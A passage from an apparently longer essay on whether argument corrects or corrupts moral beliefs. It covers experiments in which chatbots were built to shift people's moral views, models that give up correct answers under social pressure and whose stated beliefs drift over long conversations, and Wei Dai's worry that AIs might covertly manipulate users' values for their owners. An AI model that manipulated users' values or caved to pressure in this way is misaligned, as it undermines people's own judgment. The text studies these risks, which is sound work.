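How much of the change lasted is also in doubt. The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again. To check for this, Teng and colleagues divided the neutral rounds into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group changed significantly within the session, so the immediate effect of the conversations is probably real. But two weeks later the high ratings in the neutral rounds had fallen too, while those in the persuasion rounds had stayed about the same, so the gap between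 them had narrowed.

Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. The conversations had no consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers, and the researchers did not measure behaviour.

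In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to chatbots, which avoids the problem with extreme ratings. They built one chatbot from GPT-4o to reason from deontological principles, which treat morality as following rules such as not harming innocent people. They built another to reason from utilitarian principles, which favour whatever produces the most well-being overall.

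The researchers used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts to measure how strongly people leaned toward utilitarian and deontological reasoning. In ten dilemmas, the harm would do enough good that a utilitarian would accept it. In the other ten, it would do less good, so both kinds of reasoning would reject it. Suppose a person rejects 90% of the harms that do less good and 50% of those that do more. Her utilitarian score is the difference, 0.4. Her deontological score is the 50% divided by the share of her responses that the utilitarian score leaves unexplained, which is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Someone who cares a great deal about consequences and also hates to cause harm can score high on both.

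In the first experiment, 124 people answered all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with their assigned chatbot and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone once more. The table shows the average scores for the inclination each chatbot promoted, on a scale where zero is about average and one unit is roughly a standard deviation.

| Chatbot's principles | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
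|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

About 70% to 80% of each gain remained after two weeks. Lyu and colleagues think participants had internalised the chatbots' arguments, but the dilemmas were the same every time, so some participants may instead have remembered how they answered after the discussion. A new set of dilemmas would better test whether they had adopted a principle.

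In the second experiment, 274 Americans answered the dilemmas alone or with one of the chatbots, then rated 11 policies that none of the chatbots had discussed. The researchers estimated how much each chatbot changed support for these policies indirectly, by changing people's moral inclinations. The deontological chatbot indirectly lowered people's stated willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable indirect effect. These estimates depend on a statistical model of why people's views changed, and they concern how people said they would vote, not how they actually voted.

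The 11 policies included free choice about abortion, restrictions on owning guns, and the torture of terrorists. Most people would see lower support as an improvement for some of these policies and a change for the worse for others. Judging whether the chatbot improved participants' moral views would therefore require settling several of the questions that Americans disagree about most.

### Language models as moral judges

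A deliberator might hope to avoid these influences by asking a language model to judge the arguments. But models have weaknesses of their own.

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models decided whether the writer, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. The researchers then had another model rewrite the posts without changing the conflict and counted how often the verdicts changed.

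Trivial edits to a post, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. Verdicts changed about as often, 4% to 13% of the time, when the models judged the same unedited post twice. Rewriting the post from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

The label "point of view" may overstate how much the narrator's perspective affected verdicts. Rewriting the posts in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, but the originals were already in the first person, and rewriting them in the first person without the forum's usual language still changed 21.3%. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from removing the forum's style or from the different instructions that went with the new version.

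The researchers also added single sentences meant to influence the verdict. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault, but three blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Across all the posts, such self-defence made models slightly *more* likely to blame the writer. Saying that other people had blamed the writer had a larger effect in the same direction. That sentence might be relevant, since the writer's friends may know something about the case, or it might just put pressure on the model.

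How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered at least as much as how the post was written. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts, and moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5%. When the researchers gave the models the post without instructions, more than half the verdicts changed. The models then tended to offer support and practical advice, and they blamed the writer alone in 9% of cases, compared with 38% when instructed to give a verdict first. Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more consistent.

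An ethics committee that uses a model could therefore get a different verdict by rearranging the instructions. The committee should try several arrangements before relying on the verdict, especially when the model blames nobody or everybody, since those verdicts changed most often.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models resist pressure selectively. They asked nine models questions with two possible answers, then asked them again with a note claiming that leading experts, or nearly everyone, had chosen a particular answer. The note gave no reason for the choice. Ideally, a model should be more willing to change its answer when the note points to the right one.

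| Questions | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note | Right answers abandoned after a misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

The "right" answers to the moral questions came from ETHICS, a set of questions with standard answers, which Kim and Flanigan do not claim are moral truths. They conclude that models can partly tell helpful from misleading pressure about facts, but not about morality. Models followed both helpful and misleading moral pressure more often when asked to reason briefly before answering, and less often when told to judge independently.

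However, before any pressure, the models matched the standard moral answers only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Even GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, scored 48.6%. If a model's first answers are no better than guesses, there is no reason to expect it to defend the right ones more firmly than the wrong ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models would be equally indiscriminate about moral questions they can answer well. GPT-4o's score is also surprising because the questions include common-sense morality, and it is possibly low because something went wrong when the researchers converted the questions to a two-answer format.

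Both studies tested older models, and newer ones may give steadier judgments. The methods are still useful because anyone can repeat them with a new model.

### Testing a moral change without ground truth

Suppose a committee approves a new cage for hens after a long conversation with a chatbot. The committee has no known correct answer to compare its verdict with, so it can't check directly whether its judgment has improved. It could instead check whether the verdict stays the same when irrelevant details of the case change, whether the chatbot could have shifted the members' views just as far in the opposite direction, and whether the members still endorse the verdict later, once they know how the chatbot was trying to influence them.

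If two versions of a case differ only in irrelevant ways but receive different verdicts, at least one verdict must be wrong, though the difference doesn't show which. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models changed 24.3% of their verdicts when the posts were in a different style. If style was irrelevant and each case had one right verdict, at least 12% of the verdicts across the two versions must have been wrong.

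Consistency across irrelevant changes is only a minimum requirement. A judge who blamed the writer every time would never contradict herself, and a slaveholder's views about slavery might be just as consistent. People also have to agree on which changes are irrelevant, which can itself be a moral question. Kumar and May, for example, think that having just considered Push is relevant to Switch. Committee members might likewise disagree about whether it matters to the wrongness of pain that an animal is a hen rather than a dog.

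Researchers can test for movement in opposite directions by randomly assigning a persuader to argue for or against the same moral claim. Suppose the persuader moves people *a* points toward whichever side it argues for, plus *m* points if that side has more merit or minus *m* points if it has less. It then moves people *a* + *m* points toward the better view and *a* − *m* points toward the worse one, so half the difference is *m*. If the two movements are equal, a person's change of mind shows only which side the persuader was told to take.

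Unequal movement toward two opposing views is harder to interpret, because prejudice can produce it as easily as merit can. Slaveholders would move further toward a defence of slavery than toward a criticism of it. Equal movement can also mislead if researchers average over many questions. If the stricter view is right about half of them and the more lenient view is right about the rest, a persuader could move people equally far toward each view on average, even though it moved them further toward the right view on every question.

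Neither chatbot experiment meets this standard. Teng and colleagues chose which way the chatbot would argue based on each person's first rating, so the people it made stricter started with different views from those it made more lenient. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots each raised the inclination they promoted by about 0.8, but this doesn't establish equal movement, because the two inclinations are not opposites and the researchers combined answers to many dilemmas. The results show that chatbots can promote quite different moral views, but not that merit made no difference.

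A view that a person still endorses after a delay and disclosure comes closest to what people usually mean by a considered judgment. A delay lets the mood of the conversation pass, and disclosure lets her reconsider arguments she may have trusted for the wrong reasons. Both chatbot experiments included a delay, but neither is reported to have told participants about the chatbot's instructions before asking for their views again.

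Delay alone isn't enough, since people can remember a conclusion and forget that it came from a chatbot they had no reason to trust. As the experiments on feedback showed, people who never learn the right answers may keep trusting an adviser that is always wrong. But disclosure can make people overcorrect. A person who learns that a chatbot was pushing her toward leniency might reject everything it said, including a good point about the pressure the manager was under. It would be better to show her the arguments again with the best replies to them, so that she can judge the arguments themselves and not just their source.

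Even then, her endorsement would depend on her own standards. The ideally coherent Caligula from the debate over quasi-realism would still endorse torture, however long he waited and whatever was disclosed to him. Like the other two tests, this one is better at detecting poorly grounded changes of mind than at confirming sound ones.

### Moral reasoning over years

All these experiments lasted weeks at most. Kumar and May argue that moral reasoning does most of its good over much longer periods, when people who trust and respect each other keep talking. Their example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation notorious for picketing military funerals and denouncing gay people. She debated strangers on Twitter for years, and some of them became friends. They pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs, and in 2012 she left the church. She says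 their kindness made her willing to listen, but that without the arguments she might never have changed her mind.

Kumar and May think something similar happened on a larger scale with gay rights. Many straight people discovered that a friend or relative they already admired was gay. They saw nothing wrong with this person, so they concluded that there was nothing wrong with gay strangers either. A large study that Kumar and May cite found that anti-gay bias fell by 33% in about a decade.

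A common objection is that argument had little to do with such changes. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that the arguments against slavery, duelling and foot-binding were well known long before those practices ended. Another philosopher, Nigel Pleasants, thinks that slavery ended partly because wage labour offered an alternative. Kumar and May reply that arguments may need many years to work, and that a practical alternative can be part of the reasoning. For example, someone who accepts that factory farming is cruel may still think she has no choice but to eat meat, until she tries a good vegetarian restaurant.

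This is plausible and a good reason not to judge moral reasoning by a five-minute conversation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the experimental evidence. Phelps-Roper is one person describing her own change of mind, and Kumar and May themselves warn that introspection is a poor guide to whether reasoning or emotion caused such a change. The decline in anti-gay bias had many possible causes.

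Some who argue that discussion improves moral views avoid disputes about moral truth by relying on changes that almost everyone now regards as progress, such as the decline of prejudice. These cases can show that reasoning sometimes helps, but not how often, because they were chosen for how they turned out. Those who make this argument acknowledge that people may also develop and spread arguments that benefit their own group. Slaveholders also had friends they trusted and respected, and decades to exchange arguments, yet many continued to defend slavery. To find out whether long discussion usually improves moral views, a historian would have to count its failures as well, and rely on her own moral views to recognise them.

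## What repeated rounds of argument do to moral beliefs

Someone who argues about a moral question for years goes through many rounds of deliberation. Each round can correct a mistake or introduce one, so her final beliefs depend on how often each happens.

### A model with two states

Suppose a deliberator's view on some question is either true or false. If it is false, each round of argument corrects it with probability *c*. If it is true, each round corrupts it with probability *e*, leaving her with a false view. If *p* is the chance that her view is true before a round, the chance afterwards is:

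*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

This stops changing when corruptions and corrections balance, which happens when *pe* equals (1 − *p*)*c*. The long-run chance that her view is true is therefore:

*c* / (*c* + *e*)

The long-run chance that her view is true is one third if *c* is 0.05 and *e* is 0.10, and two thirds if the rates are swapped. Her starting view makes no difference in the long run because each round shrinks the gap between the current chance and the long-run one, by 15% in both examples. The table shows the chance that her view is true.

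| Rounds | *c* = 0.05, *e* = 0.10, starting true | *c* = 0.05, *e* = 0.10, starting false | *c* = 0.10, *e* = 0.05, starting true | *c* = 0.10, *e* = 0.05, starting false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 19% | 81% | 37% |
| 10 | 46% | 27% | 73% | 54% |
| 20 | 36% | 32% | 68% | 64% |
| Long run | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Only the ratio of the two rates affects the long-run figure. A more cautious deliberator who halved both rates would reach the same figure but take about twice as long.

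Another round of argument can make a well-informed group less accurate even when false views are more likely to be corrected than true views are to be corrupted. Suppose an ethics committee has the right view on 80% of the questions it handles, with *c* at 0.10 and *e* at 0.05. Another round would correct 2% of its views and corrupt 4%, because it holds four times as many true views as false ones. At these rates, another round helps on average only if the committee is right on less than two thirds of the questions, which is the long-run figure.

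Moral questions also often have more than two possible answers. Suppose there are ten, only one is true, and each round gives the deliberator a 10% chance of switching to one of the other nine at random. Then *e* is 0.10, *c* is about 0.011, and the long-run chance of holding the true answer is 10%.

Nobody can measure *c* and *e* for basic moral premises, but experiments by Jones and colleagues give a rough idea of the rates for questions about physics and logic. Their AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 71% of the time when arguing for false ones. If someone kept meeting an adviser like this that always disagreed with her, she would hold the true answer only about 53% of the time in the long run. Real people would presumably stop listening, but the example shows that a modest advantage for true answers helps little when people are easy to persuade in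 both directions.

### How a false view becomes a stable attractor

The deliberator's long-run chance of holding a true view approaches zero as *c* does, however rarely she loses true views. If she has a 1% chance of losing a true view in each round (*e* = 0.01) and a 0.1% chance of correcting a false one (*c* = 0.001), a true view lasts 100 rounds on average and a false one lasts 1,000, so she is right about 9% of the time. If *c* is exactly zero, she never recovers from her first mistake, and with *e* still at 0.01, she has a 37% chance of avoiding that mistake for 100 rounds.

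*c* has been fixed in the model so far, but adopting a false view can lower *c*, because the deliberator uses her revised beliefs to judge the next argument. Someone who decides that hens' pain doesn't matter will find arguments about broken bones irrelevant, and she may stop reading about hens.

Suppose someone who has just adopted a false view has a 10% chance of correcting it in the first round of argument, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on. Even with unlimited rounds, their chance of correcting it is only about 19%, and nearly all of that chance comes in the first few rounds. If the chance stayed at 10% each round, they would certainly correct it eventually.

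True views can become entrenched in the same way. A person who has thought hard about why slavery is wrong may become very difficult to talk out of that belief. If both true and false views harden quickly, a person's starting view and the first few arguments she hears affect where she ends up.

### When agreement is weak evidence

A group might be reassured when many people think carefully about a question and reach the same view. The more often such people would agree on a false view, the less reassuring their agreement should be.

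Suppose a moral view is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, a group of reflective people would agree on it 80% of the time. If it is false, they would still agree on it 60% of the time, because they share a bias toward it. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that the view is true given their agreement is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

Their agreement raises the probability that their view is true only from 50% to 57%. If they agreed on the false view just 10% of the time, the probability would rise to 89%.

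Suppose instead that each of ten people decides independently, and would accept the view 80% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. If all ten accept it, the probability that it is true rises to about 95%. But if all ten follow the same bias, the tenth person's agreement adds no evidence to the first's. A unanimous meeting of slaveholders is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between slaveholders and the people they enslaved, who had opposite interests in the answer.

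### How discussion moves groups

Group polarization is the tendency of a group that already leans one way to lean further that way after discussion. In the 1970s, the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained it with persuasive arguments theory, which holds that a person's position depends on the arguments she can think of and how persuasive she finds them. Discussion moves her when other members mention arguments she hadn't considered. If most members lean toward one side, most of the new arguments will probably favour that side.

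Suppose six committee members know nine arguments between them about a proposed rule, six for it and three against. At first, each member knows two arguments for the rule and one against, though not the same ones. After everyone has spoken, each knows all nine. Each now knows three more arguments for the rule than against it, up from one, so if the arguments are equally strong, each has more reason to support the rule than before. Every member has responded sensibly to new information, and every argument may be sound. But if the committee had begun with different members, the same process might have moved it the other way.

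This theory suggests that polarization should slow once everyone has heard all the arguments. But it may continue if members' new views lead them to think of new arguments, as in the repeated procedure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested that a group that meets repeatedly might shift further each time. He also stressed that people want others in the group to think well of them, so part of the shift may have little to do with arguments.

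In 2005, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested polarization on current political and moral questions. They recruited people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city in Colorado, and from Colorado Springs, a more conservative one. Participants discussed same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty in small groups with others from their own city, and gave their views privately before and after. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, while members of the same group came to agree more.

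If there is a right answer about civil unions, at least one city moved away from it, though the experiment doesn't show which. Sunstein does not treat polarization as bad in itself. Abolitionists were right about slavery, and talking to each other presumably strengthened their opposition to it. But a participant in either city who took their group's growing agreement as evidence would have made the mistake described above.

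When Vinokur and Burnstein put people with opposing views together, the two sides tended to move closer. Sunstein notes that they converged more on obscure factual questions, such as the population of the United States in 1900, than on familiar public disputes such as capital punishment. This is discouraging for moral deliberation, since people who have argued about a question for years have probably heard most of the other side's arguments.

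### Language models over many turns

Text from earlier in a conversation can influence a language model's later answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Jiayi Geng and colleagues measured how far models' stated beliefs shifted as that text built up. They report a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and a 27.2% shift in Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. In tasks where each choice of tool implied a belief, the models' choices changed in line with their stated beliefs.

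These figures show that someone who consults a model at the end of a long conversation may get a different moral opinion from the one she would have got at the start. They don't show whether the models' views became better or worse. She can easily check for a shift by asking the same question in a new conversation, which wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the earlier one.

When several models discuss a case, the rules of the discussion also affect the verdict. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned blame in everyday dilemmas. When the models answered at the same time and then saw each other's answers, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict at most about 3% of the time, while the other two changed theirs 28% to 41% of the time. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 became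 much more likely to go along with earlier speakers.

Suppose two models disagree, and in each round the first switches sides with probability 0.03 and the second with probability 0.35. If they continue until they agree, the two-state formula predicts that they will settle on the first model's original verdict about 92% of the time (0.35 / (0.35 + 0.03)). The result is the same whichever verdict is right, but an observer who saw only the final agreement might think the better argument had won.

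### Whether idealized reflection would find the truth

Idealized reflection would involve a great many rounds of argument under very good conditions. It would remove some causes of error, such as haste and missing facts, but philosophers disagree about whether that would be enough.

Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, considers the question for people who believe in objective moral facts that have no causal effects. He starts with the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that evolution shaped our basic values without regard to any such facts, so our moral beliefs are probably mostly false. We reflect by testing some of these beliefs against others, and if most of them are false, we have few true ones to test against.

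Hayward agrees that reflection can't reach the truth from mostly false beliefs, but he denies that ours are mostly false. He points out that when we explain why our eyes are reliable, we assume the world is roughly as it looks. If we may make a similar assumption about morality, moral truth has something to do with altruism and cooperation, and evolution would have given us some true beliefs about it.

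Evolution would have given us false moral beliefs too. Favouring relatives unfairly was useful to our ancestors, and many of them thought it legitimate. Hayward concludes that we start with a mixture of true and false beliefs and have to separate them. He argues that we can't do this by asking which beliefs seem most plausible, because a medieval samurai might find his beliefs about honour more plausible than his belief that altruism is good.

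Hayward doesn't expect reflection to separate them either. Removing contradictions would eliminate some errors, but moral beliefs seldom strictly contradict each other. "We have a reason to do the most good" and "we have a reason not to lie" can both be true, even when only a lie would do the most good. Philosophers usually also revise their views to make them simpler and more systematic, but Hayward sees no reason to assume that objective moral facts are simple or free of conflict. If two conflicting beliefs are both true, someone who drops one to make her view tidier corrupts it. In the model's terms, a search for coherence can raise *e* without raising *c* much.

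A defender of reflection might answer that if most of our starting beliefs are true, a belief that conflicts with many of them is probably false. This works if true moral beliefs tend to support each other more than false ones do, which is the kind of assumption Hayward thinks needs an argument. Even if his objection is right, coherent views can still be useful, because people can explain them to each other and use them to make decisions. He suggests that this may be what moral theorists are really after.

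The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different problem, which applies to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value. On this view, whatever values the idealizing procedure produces are correct, so nobody can say whether a change in her values is a correction or a corruption until someone has chosen a procedure.

One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She would call this brainwashing before reading the book and insight afterwards. Whether her idealized self is an egoist may depend on whether the idealization includes reading the novel.

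Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the procedure:

- We could give the idealized person full information, without asking what the real person wants. But information alone might not settle how she should resolve conflicts between her values, and the order in which she learned things could affect where she ended up. A being that knew everything might also be so unlike her that she had little reason to defer to it.
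- She could choose the procedure herself. But she may be torn between procedures, and her present choice could be a mistake that the procedure then has no way to correct.
- Her idealized self could choose it, but this is circular. A procedure that brainwashed her could easily leave her approving of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith allows that many reasonable procedures might lead to similar results, and that some vagueness may be harmless. If the procedures don't converge, he thinks a person has to decide for herself how much authority to give each of her possible idealized selves. His worry that reflection may have no single result differs from that of Hayward's realist, who worries that reflection might miss a truth that already exists.

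### Whether AI assistants would corrupt or correct moral views

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, thinks even an AI that sincerely wanted to help could damage people's values. While trying to find out what they most want, it might come across arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Other AI systems might look for such arguments on purpose, to benefit their owners. Dai thinks attackers would have an advantage, because it is easy to measure whether someone has changed her mind but hard to specify the difference between manipulating her and informing her.

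The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was more hopeful when he and Dai discussed this in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019). Shah expected the people overseeing advanced AI to care about getting philosophy right and to know that their values might drift. He thought a corrigible AI (one that accepts correction from the people in charge of it) would probably be careful about this if they told it to be. He was less sure about deliberate manipulation, which he saw mainly as a problem of incentives and policy.

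Dai replied that companies compete for users, so an AI may have to do what its users want even if they don't care about philosophical caution. If overseers had control instead, their great power could corrupt them in another way. A cautious AI would also need to ask its overseers many questions, which might change the overseers' values.

Shah answered that people could ask the AI to help develop a theory of value corruption and to hold back risky questions until the theory was ready. Dai doubted it could help enough in time, because working out what counts as good philosophical reasoning is itself a philosophical problem, and AI might speed up technology much faster than philosophy. Shah suspected the gap between the two might narrow, since humans are barely capable of philosophy, leaving more room for improvement, but he called this intuition extremely fragile and probably wrong.

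In a more recent exchange with Dai, a philosopher working on AI safety described what such help might look like. An assistant without philosophical views could set out every position on a question, the serious objections to each, the replies, and so on. Human philosophers can spend whole careers on a small part of such a map and still make mistakes. Dai pointed out that the number of arguments grows exponentially with each layer of replies, and that philosophers who have read the same literature still disagree. If each argument had three serious replies, the tenth layer would contain 59,049 arguments. Someone would have to choose which parts of the map to explore, and people might be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusions.

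The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, would let AI do more. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he thinks AIs would probably get closer to those answers than humans do. He describes two main ways AIs could find them.

In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning rather than on whether they agree with the AIs' conclusions. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on the common experience that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. But a preference for fluent or fashionable arguments could pass from one generation of graders to the next along with skill. If each generation had a 5% chance of introducing a serious error of taste that later ones couldn't detect, the chance of getting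 through 20 generations without one would be only 36%.

The second plan comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the effects of advanced AI. Developers would train AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which AIs do best on questions with checkable answers, then ask those AIs the moral questions. This would be better than trusting whichever AI sounds wisest, because developers could check at least some of the AIs' answers.

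However, a method that works for physics may not work for basic moral premises. Hayward argues that simplicity may be a good guide in science because scientists have found that simple theories often turn out to be true, but nobody has found the same for ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right methods may differ, and that if beliefs start from the wrong place, careful reasoning may make them more coherent but no more accurate. He hopes that AIs without common human biases would start with better intuitions.

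He also proposes comparing different models and trusting them where they agree. But he expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, which would give them a shared source of error. If every model got the view that hens matter little from human writing, their agreement is mainly evidence of what people have written.

### Telling correction from drift

Researchers can apply the two-state model without knowing which moral view is true, by observing how often people switch views. Suppose that in each round 10% of those who accept the cages come to oppose them, and 2% of opponents come to accept them. If these rates stay the same, 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or about 83%, will oppose the cages in the long run. Opposition might reach that level because the cages are wrong or because the deliberators share a bias against them, and the switching rates alone don't establish which.

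To help separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the discussion with farmers, vegetarians, people from countries with little factory farming, and language models trained on different texts. If all these groups moved toward the same view, a bias that only some of them had would be a less likely explanation. If each group instead moved further toward the view it started with, as in Colorado, its final confidence would be little evidence about the morality of the cages.

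Researchers could test the effect of argument order in a similar way, by randomly assigning each participant one of the 120 possible orders of five arguments. If 60% of the participants ended up opposing the cages and 40% accepting them, depending on which argument came first, then at least 40% would have reached the wrong answer, assuming there is a single right one.

Several more rounds would then be useful. If the rates of change are fixed, the effect of the first argument should fade, as the effect of the starting view does in the table. If the groups still differ after everyone has heard every argument several times, early impressions have probably become entrenched. Convergence would be more reassuring, though the groups would also converge if a false view attracted everyone.

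A third test is whether a change can be reversed. After people change their minds, someone who still holds their old view could present the best case for it, along with any new evidence. A person who has corrected a mistake need not change back, but she should be able to say what would make her less confident. If she accepted the cages because she believed that hens fare well in them, evidence of broken bones should trouble her. But she may have almost no chance of correcting a mistake if she now thinks that nothing about the hens could matter.

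A change in moral belief is easier to reverse if some record of the earlier view survives. Dai warns that any values corrupted before developers build in a way to recover them will probably stay corrupted. A committee could ask two members to stay out of a long discussion and read the arguments afterward. A user of a language model can show the arguments to a saved copy that has not seen the earlier conversation.

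If the members who stayed out find the arguments much less convincing than their colleagues do, the committee has a reason to avoid decisions it can't reverse. For example, it could approve the new cages for a one-year trial instead of signing a ten-year contract. The members who stayed out may still be wrong, just as the altruist may be wrong about the novel she hasn't read.

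## When to resist an argument one cannot refute

A committee member who stayed out of a long discussion may read the winning argument afterward, find no mistake in it, and still not believe its conclusion. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when someone is justified in resisting an argument in which she can find no flaw, and when resisting it is just dogmatism. Anyone who argues better than she does could talk her into anything if she were never justified in resisting, but no argument could correct her if she always were.

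### Being surer of the conclusion than of the premises

The philosopher G. E. Moore claimed to prove that the external world exists by holding up his hands. Sceptics had argued that nobody knows such things, and Moore did not try to find the mistake in their arguments. *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* (McPherson 2009) quotes his reply to an argument by Bertrand Russell that rested on four assumptions. Moore said he was more certain that he was holding a pencil than that any one of the four was true, "let alone all four".

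Arguments with several premises are weaker than they look. If an argument has four independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but this argument gives it only about 66% support. Someone who is 95% sure that the conclusion is false therefore has stronger grounds for her view than the argument gives against it.

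She should still change her mind a little. Suppose she judged the premises and the conclusion separately, before noticing that the premises entail the conclusion. She must now rule out the possibility that all the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The table shows how confident she should then be in the conclusion.

| Argument | Chance that all the premises are true | Confidence in the conclusion before | Confidence after |
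|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent premises, each 90% likely | 66% | 5% | 13% |
| The same argument | 66% | 50% | 74% |
| Four premises, each 90% likely, that stand or fall together | 90% | 5% | 34% |
| Two independent premises, each 99% likely | 98% | 5% | 73% |

In the first row, her confidence in each premise also falls from 90% to about 73%, though she has no idea which one is false. In the last row, a short argument with very secure premises overturns a view she was 95% sure of. The Moorean reply therefore gives little protection against short arguments and works best against long ones, where an error at any one of many steps would be enough to defeat the argument.

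In *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, McPherson (2014) describes four friends who each work out how to split a restaurant bill. Three get $18.62 and the fourth gets $16.27. It is reasonable to believe the three without checking where the fourth went wrong, because they are unlikely to have all made exactly the same mistake. But this is reasonable only when the evidence is much stronger on one side. If one friend remembers a kitchen as beige and a slightly more observant friend remembers it as yellow, the sensible response is to suspend judgment.

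The restaurant case also shows that the Moorean reply assumes the deliberator's confidence reflects good evidence. McPherson points out that confidence can come from wishful thinking, so he suggests looking for other signs that a belief is well supported. These include whether people without philosophical training share it, how many other beliefs would have to change if it were false, whether giving it up would mean distrusting basic ways of learning such as perception, and whether we can credibly explain why people would hold it even if it were false.

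"I have hands" meets these standards very well. "Torturing innocent children for fun is wrong" meets the standard of confidence, but McPherson thinks moral beliefs generally do worse on the others. People disagree about morality a great deal, they adjust their values to excuse their own conduct, and powerful groups have an interest in what everyone else believes is right. He thinks these explanations of moral beliefs are credible enough to lower one's confidence, though he doesn't conclude that they are correct.

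### Fantl's case for a closed mind

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further in his 2018 book *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. By an open mind he means a willingness to become less confident after spending time with an argument, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. He thinks people sometimes shouldn't have one. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, summarises his argument in three steps:

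1. A person can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though she can't find anything wrong with an argument against it.
2. If she knows something, she should do whatever that fact gives her a decisive reason to do.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident in its conclusion.

So if she knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone when he shot President Kennedy, she knows that any argument to the contrary is misleading, and she should disregard it. She may still discuss it, for example to persuade a friend or out of curiosity.

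Fantl thinks an amateur can sometimes dismiss an argument more safely than an expert can. An amateur probably wouldn't recognise a flaw in a technical argument even if there were one, so finding none gives her little reason to accept it. An expert who finds no flaw has more reason to worry. If the amateur learns that the experts can't find a flaw either, she has new evidence that the argument may be sound, and dismissing it becomes less safe. Fantl also thinks nobody needs training in ethics to know that some acts are horribly wrong.

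Fantl makes a good case that a critic can't just complain that "you haven't refuted my argument." The critic also has to show that the other person didn't know what she claimed to know. But Fantl's rule applies only to people who do know, and he acknowledges that his book offers little advice on how to tell. He compares it to the rule that a dish without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy. That rule is true, but a cook who is wrong about the ingredients could kill someone by following it. The comparison is fair, except that the cook can read the label. Someone who wants to check whether she knows the answer to a basic moral question has mostly her own conviction and more arguments to go on.

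### The dogmatism paradox

Fantl's argument resembles a paradox that Saul Kripke presented in a lecture in 1972 and Gilbert Harman published the following year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives Harman's version. If I know that something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it.

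This seems absurd in ordinary cases. Suppose I know my car is in the car park, and my reliable colleague Doug tells me he saw a car just like it being towed. By the reasoning above, I may ignore Doug, then a phone call from the towing company, and then the empty parking space.

Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before Doug spoke, I knew that any report like his would be misleading. Now that I have heard him, I no longer know where my car is, so I no longer know that his report is misleading. Fantl could agree about Doug, since he claims only that knowledge sometimes survives a compelling counterargument, but neither he nor Harman gives a test for when it does.

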